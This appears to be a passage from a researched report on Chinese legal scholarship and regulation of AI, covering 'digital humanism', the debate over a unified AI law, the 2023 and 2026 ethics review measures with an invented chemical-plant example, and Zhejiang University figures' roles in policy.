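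The school's most ambitious argument about the law that should govern AI comes from Cheng Le, who has written about generative AI since at least 2023. Mao and Xu (2025), in *Navigating the Ethical Landscape of AI Innovation*, cite Cheng's 2023 article on ChatGPT when they describe China as balancing "safe and controllable" AI against innovation. Cheng and Gong (2026), in *A Logical Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence Governance on the Path of Humanism*, go much further, arguing that large language models are giving rise to a new kind of intelligent entity, in "species-level antagonism" with humanity. People want governments to act early, yet AI develops unpredictably. In response, Cheng and Gong propose "digital humanism", which they apply at four levels.

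| Level | Risk | What human-centred governance requires |
|---|---|---|
| Geographical | Competing regions adopt incompatible rules | Inclusive, reciprocal cooperation and an international framework |
| Technical | People cannot understand or control AI | "Technology for good": more explainable and controllable models |
| Ethical | Bias leads to discrimination, and lifelike AI disrupts human relationships | Human welfare comes first |
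| Legal | Values change faster than law, and catastrophic risks may exceed its reach | More adaptable law, through "democratic dynamism", with wider scope and stronger powers |

The technical requirements are the closest to legal rules. A legislator could require developers to give reasons for certain decisions or to let an operator stop the system, and an inspector could check both. A ban on discrimination would also work as a rule if it named the protected groups and a test for unequal treatment. Reciprocity, human welfare and "democratic dynamism" are aims, and someone would still have to decide who must do what to achieve them.

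Cheng and Gong worry that law needs to be stable while the values of a digital society keep changing, and that current law may be unable to handle a catastrophe. The second worry is plausible because much of the law works after the harm, through compensation and punishment, and neither is much use after a catastrophe.

Some Chinese jurists see less danger. In a symposium by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *人工智能法:必要性与可行性* ("An AI law: necessity and feasibility"), Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue of Beihang University complained that risk prevention had become the standard approach in the field. They wrote that even after Sora and Claude arrived, the risks had become fairly stable and had not gone far beyond what legislators had imagined. They wanted innovation to be the first aim of an AI law. They were judging the systems of early 2024, and AI has become far more capable since. Their argument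 also does little to address worries about future catastrophes.

A harder problem for Cheng and Gong is that they stress AI's unpredictability but also call for reliable predictions of where it is going. Pan's forecast that machines would not become generally superior to humans for 60 years shows how badly an expert can misjudge this. They could reply that adaptable law is useful precisely when forecasts fail, but then they would not need the forecasts. "Human-centred" also leaves open which humans' interests should prevail. In Liao's smart home, the teenager, the parents and the police all have interests, so putting people first does not settle whether the house should make the call.

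### Innovation, constraint and deepfakes

Mao Qiyan is a doctoral student at the law school, and Xu Ming teaches at Zhejiang Sci-Tech University, a separate institution. They share Cheng's digital humanism but concentrate on three problems that AI already causes:

- Bias is more than a technical fault. If a hiring program learns from the records of an industry dominated by men, it treats the pattern as a fact about who is suitable and repeats it.
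- Transparency has limits. Few people can understand a published algorithm. Mao and Xu also say that the designer of COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, hid behind the system's opacity when people questioned its fairness.
- Consent protects privacy poorly. Users face agreements of ten thousand words and must accept them or go without the service. Companies can also identify people by combining supposedly anonymous data, and victims struggle to prove the harm.

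The point about transparency supports Wei's approach, since a defendant gains more from a reason to dispute than from a page of code.

Mao and Xu compare the EU, the United States and China, and propose a "double helix" in which innovation and ethical and legal constraints strengthen each other. Their suggestions for these constraints are more concrete than Cheng and Gong's. They call for common standards for ethical assessment, risk reviews for high-risk technology, independent review bodies, and a real right for people to intervene in key decisions that involve AI. Legislators could turn each of these into a rule by specifying which systems it covers and who is responsible.

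The helix itself is weaker, because its two axes often conflict. Mao and Xu describe privacy and data use as in "structural opposition". They argue that regulation should adjust over time in response to technology and social feedback, but they give no test for deciding which should take priority. The journal, which De Gruyter publishes on behalf of Zhejiang University, gives 3 April 2025 as the date of both receipt and acceptance, so the article may have had little outside review.

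Zheng Guan's project, also on the university's 2025 list, is much narrower. It covers the legal governance of deepfakes "from the perspective of the digital ecosystem" (no. 25BFX166). China already requires labels on synthetic content, as Mao and Xu note. Going by the title, the project may examine how toolmakers, platforms and users should share responsibility, but this is a guess. Such a narrow subject may well lead to usable rules sooner than a general theory of governance.

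### Does China need a single AI law?

In 2023 the State Council listed an AI law among the drafts it was preparing to send to the legislature. Participants in the symposium described two drafts that Chinese academics had produced themselves by May 2024. The first, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would require a permit for activities on a "negative list" and a simpler filing for other services with many users. Seven universities wrote the second, which would put extra duties on "critical AI", including systems that strongly affect people's lives, freedom or dignity. It also has provisions on AI in the courts.

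Zhou Hui, who presented the first draft, argued that the existing rules rank too low in the legal system and cover too little. Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, an article on trust as the purpose of AI legislation, adds that scattered rules leave gaps in some places and duplicate supervision in others. Zheng Zhifeng of Southwest University of Political Science and Law accepted a general law but warned against expecting it to solve everything. He pointed out that even China's Civil Code left gaps and that jurists do not yet agree on basic questions such as property in data. He would leave those questions, and the details of uses such as self-driving cars, to later laws.

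Mao and Xu do not choose between these positions. They approve of China's separate rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, and see the generative AI rules as a first model for regulating AI as a whole. Cheng and Gong want broader, stronger law, which either a single statute or a series of amendments could provide. But their concern about catastrophe fits one argument for central coordination. At the symposium, Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology cited a British white paper on general-purpose models, which affect so many fields that they are hard to fit within any one regulator's remit.

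## Ethics review, standards and government roles

AI researchers at Zhejiang University work under rules on ethics review, in which a committee checks a research project before and during the work. Ten central bodies, including the Ministry of Science and Technology, issued the general rules in the *科技伦理审查办法(试行)* (Trial Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review). According to the ministry's record, the document is dated 7 September 2023 and was published on 8 October. It took effect that December.

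### The 2023 rules

A university, research institute, hospital or company that works on AI must set up an ethics committee if its research involves ethically "sensitive" areas, a term the measures do not define. The committee needs at least seven members, including both men and women, experts in the relevant science, ethics and law, and someone from outside the institution.

Researchers need the committee's approval for work that involves human participants, personal data or laboratory animals. They also need it for other work that may create ethical risks to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. This second category could include a great deal of applied AI. A theoretical paper like Liao's on the smart home, which uses no real family's data, would probably need no review.

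The project's leader first assesses the risks, following the committee's guidance, and applies if the project is in scope. This is a weak point, since a leader who underestimates the risks may never apply. The application contains:

- a summary of the project and its purpose
- the research plan, with the likely ethical risks, the precautions and an emergency plan
- the team's qualifications and ethics training, its funding and any conflicts of interest
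- consent forms and the sources of data, samples or animals
- a signed promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity.

The committee can approve the project, approve it subject to changes, ask for changes and review it again, or reject it. At least five members must attend, and two thirds of those present must agree. The committee normally has 30 days from accepting the application to decide, though it can extend this. An applicant who objects can appeal, but only to the same committee. It normally checks approved projects at least once a year and can suspend or stop them.

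Some projects also need expert re-review, a second check by outside experts. The 2023 list has seven kinds of research, three of which concern AI:

- systems that merge people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms, models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide "social consciousness"
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

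Some of the hybrid and autonomous systems in Pan's programme would fall into the first and third groups. Software that recommends prison sentences is not clearly on the list, even though a mistake could add years to someone's sentence.

### An invented example

Suppose a team at the university wants to build software that decides on its own when to close the valves in a chemical plant. The project is invented, but under the 2023 rules it would go through these steps:

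1. The team assesses the risks and applies to the university's committee. Its emergency plan might cover a failed sensor or a valve that closes at the wrong time.
2. The committee recognises a highly autonomous system in a dangerous setting, which puts the project on the list. It asks for a manual override, looks at the revised plan and gives preliminary approval.
3. The university applies for expert re-review. The authority in charge appoints at least five experts, none of them from the university's committee, and normally replies within 30 days. The experts check whether the committee followed the rules and judged the risks sensibly. Two thirds of the whole panel must agree on an opinion.
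4. The committee makes the final decision on the basis of that opinion. If it approves the project, the university has 30 days to enter it on a national registration platform.
5. The committee then checks the project, normally at least every six months. If the risks change greatly, for example because the team now wants to use the software at a plant near housing, both reviews start again.

The two reviews could take 60 days even without an extension, plus the time between them. The second review adds independence, because most members of the first committee are likely to be judging their colleagues. But the outside experts review the project only once, and after that the university again monitors its own research.

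### The AI rules of 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft of separate rules for AI, available in English from Georgetown's CSET as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). Applicants would have to give much more technical detail, including how their algorithms work, where the data comes from, how they will test the system and who will use it. Committees would need experts in AI and its applications as well as in ethics and law. Institutions without a capable committee could use new "service centres". Applicants would have three working days to appeal, and the committee would have seven to reconsider.

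The ministry and nine other departments issued the final version, the *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法(试行)*, on 20 March 2026, with immediate effect. The public announcement followed on 3 April, as Xinhua reported in *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The final version kept most of the draft but made some important changes.

| Subject | Draft of August 2025 | Final version of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
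| Who needs a committee | Institutions with the "necessary prerequisites" | Institutions that need one under the 2023 rules |
| Risks the applicant must assess | Those from intended use, misuse and abuse | Those from expected use |
| Privacy | No separate heading in the review | One of six headings in the review |
| Service centres | May carry out reviews and re-reviews | May do both, but not for the same project |
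| Laws named for penalties | The science and technology progress law | That law and those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information |

The first change closes a loophole that would have let an institution claim it lacked the prerequisites. The final text refers back to the 2023 rule, which applies only to sensitive areas, so Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* overstates the requirement in saying that every university and company developing AI must now have a committee.

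The second change is a real loss. The valve software's expected use is to prevent accidents, but a saboteur might use it to cause one. Under the draft, the team would have had to assess that danger. A committee can still ask about it, but the list of application materials doesn't mention misuse.

The committee must now ask more specifically whether users can control and intervene in a system, whether the system can cope with extreme conditions, and whether someone can trace what happened from its logs. It must also ask whether the developers disclose the system's purpose and logic "reasonably" and use effective methods to make it more explainable. These questions make Pan's technical preference for explainable AI something a committee can check, although the measures set no minimum standard.

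The three kinds of AI that need expert re-review stayed the same, according to an explanation in 中国电子报, an electronics industry newspaper. Universities directly under central bodies now apply straight to the relevant ministry. Zhejiang University belongs to the Ministry of Education, so the valve project would go there rather than to the province. Projects can skip re-review if they already fall under registration, filing or approval rules that cover ethics, such as those for generative AI. The 2023 exemption named only approval and similar measures, so the new wording probably lets more public-facing models skip re-review.

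The government is still working out how to put AI ethics review into practice. In May 2026 the industry ministry started a pilot in provinces with national zones for AI innovation, Xinhua reported in *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Hangzhou has one of these zones, so Zhejiang should be among the first provinces in the pilot. By late August the ministry was organising trials in several cities, according to the Beijing News.

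### The university's own arrangements

Under these rules, ethics reviewers have to make their system and procedures public. Institutions also enter their committee's membership and charter on the national platform and file a report on its work there by 31 March each year, but the measures do not require them to publish any of this. The rules therefore do not establish who sits on Zhejiang University's committee, whether it has an AI panel, or how many projects it has reviewed or turned down, and these details remain unconfirmed.

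The university's science journals have a *Policy Statement and Author Disclosure Requirements for the Use of Generative AI*. It applies to anyone who submits a paper, wherever they work, and is not a campus-wide rule.

Ren Shaobo (2026), who has served as the university's Communist Party secretary, discusses AI ethics in higher education in *以伦理治理引领人工智能时代高等教育变革*. Ren would let students and researchers use AI for literature searches, polishing, formatting and early code if they disclose it. They would still have to choose the research question, form the main ideas, build the argument, interpret key data and reach the conclusion themselves. Ren doubts that detection software is enough and wants evidence of how the work was done. Ren also argues that a person should make the final decision on admissions, degrees, promotions and student discipline, and that those affected should be able to appeal.

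These recommendations are for universities in general. The article's example from Zhejiang University is a teaching plan with general, interdisciplinary and specialist AI courses, so it does not show that the university has adopted Ren's limits as rules. It may also be hard to separate polishing from thinking, since a model that rewrites a paragraph often changes the argument too.

### Is ethics review a formality?

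Zhao Jingwu, the Beihang University jurist who thought that Chinese scholars put too much weight on AI's risks, is also critical of ethics review. In *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构*, an article on how to organise such review, Zhao (2025) writes that in practice it is often an empty formality and struggles to control the risks of AI. Zhao attributes this to confusion about its purpose, which leaves its scope, standards and procedures vague. Committees apply social norms that are not legally binding, so their verdict is a moral judgement about whether a project is reasonable.

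Zhao proposes separating general ethics committees from review committees and requiring review committees only in sensitive fields. Officials would then consider the review result alongside a safety assessment when deciding what measures to take. The 2023 rules already limit the requirement to sensitive fields, but they use one name, "ethics (review) committee", for both kinds of body, a confusion Zhao wants to end.

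It is hard to tell how common empty reviews are. That would require knowing how often committees reject projects or demand serious changes, and under the rules, that sort of information goes to the government. Liu Junrong, a medical ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, said in an interview with Zhang (2026), in *AI与伦理* ("AI and ethics"), that review committees vary in ability and that researchers must follow the approved plan in practice, not just on paper. Liu was talking mainly about medicine, but a committee that does not understand an AI system is also likely to check only the paperwork.

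Others are more positive, though not in reply to Zhao. Before Zhao's article, Zhou, Sun and Zhou (2024) praised the 2023 rules for making clear who is responsible and for introducing expert re-review. In *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026), the expert Wei Yiming called the 2026 rules an "important extension, refinement and improvement" of the system. These rules partly address Zhao's complaint by giving committees specific questions to ask about AI. But the complaint about formality still applies, because a committee can ask every question and accept weak answers.

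### Standards and principles

The 2026 rules encourage universities to help write, test and promote standards for AI ethics, which Wu Fei and Pan had called for in 2020. In 2019 the national AI standardisation group had already published a report on AI's ethical risks, and a national committee on AI governance had issued principles for responsible AI. In 2021 the committee issued ethical norms for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI.

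Pan headed the Strategic Advisory Committee, which was separate from the governance committee chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. Pan's role therefore does not establish that Zhejiang University contributed to these documents. Only the contributor and membership lists could establish that someone from the university took part, and they would not show what that person wrote.

### Wu Zhaohui in government

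Wu Zhaohui, a computer scientist, was president of Zhejiang University before becoming vice-minister of science and technology. In November 2023 he represented China at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and said that all countries, whatever their size, have equal rights to develop and use AI. China and the other governments there signed a declaration on AI's risks.

Wu gave a fuller account at the China Development Forum in Beijing on 24 March 2024, according to the China Development Research Foundation's summary. Wu said AI was moving from a "2.0" stage, represented by deep learning, to a "3.0" stage in which large and small models work together. Wu's "2.0" differs from Pan's AI 2.0, which was meant to go beyond deep learning alone. Wu's four "spaces" (people, the physical world, intelligent machines and the virtual world) are closer to Pan's three.

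Wu said much more about risk than Pan had in 2016. Wu warned that generative models can produce falsehoods so cheaply that people stop trusting true information, that users may become emotionally dependent on AI, and that systems that surpass people in some fields could threaten humanity's common interests. Wu wanted AI to stay under human control, with better protection of data and privacy, ethical norms for developers and negotiated international rules. Wu listed the 2019 principles and the 2021 norms among the government's achievements and said the government encouraged companies to set up ethics committees.

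The speech gives no method for keeping a system under control once it outperforms the people supervising it. It is also a serving official's statement of government policy. Wu's career links the university to the ministry, but that does not make the policy the university's work.

### A workshop at the Internet Governance Forum

On 10 December 2021, Zhejiang University's College of Media and International Culture and a college at Pennsylvania State University co-hosted a workshop on AI ethics at the Internet Governance Forum in Katowice, Poland. The forum is a United Nations meeting for discussion and makes no binding rules. According to the university's *Joint efforts called for to promote AI ethics* (2021), 70 people took part, in person or online, and the forum's advisory group chose the workshop proposal from a few hundred.

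Wei Lu, the college's dean, asked government, the media and the public to deal with AI's risks together. Fang Xingdong, a professor there who co-organised the workshop, wanted countries to move from agreeing in discussions to building institutions. Other speakers raised the legal status of AI and the harm it could do to small businesses. The university's account mentions no joint proposal or later project, so the workshop is better evidence of international contacts than of influence on AI rules.
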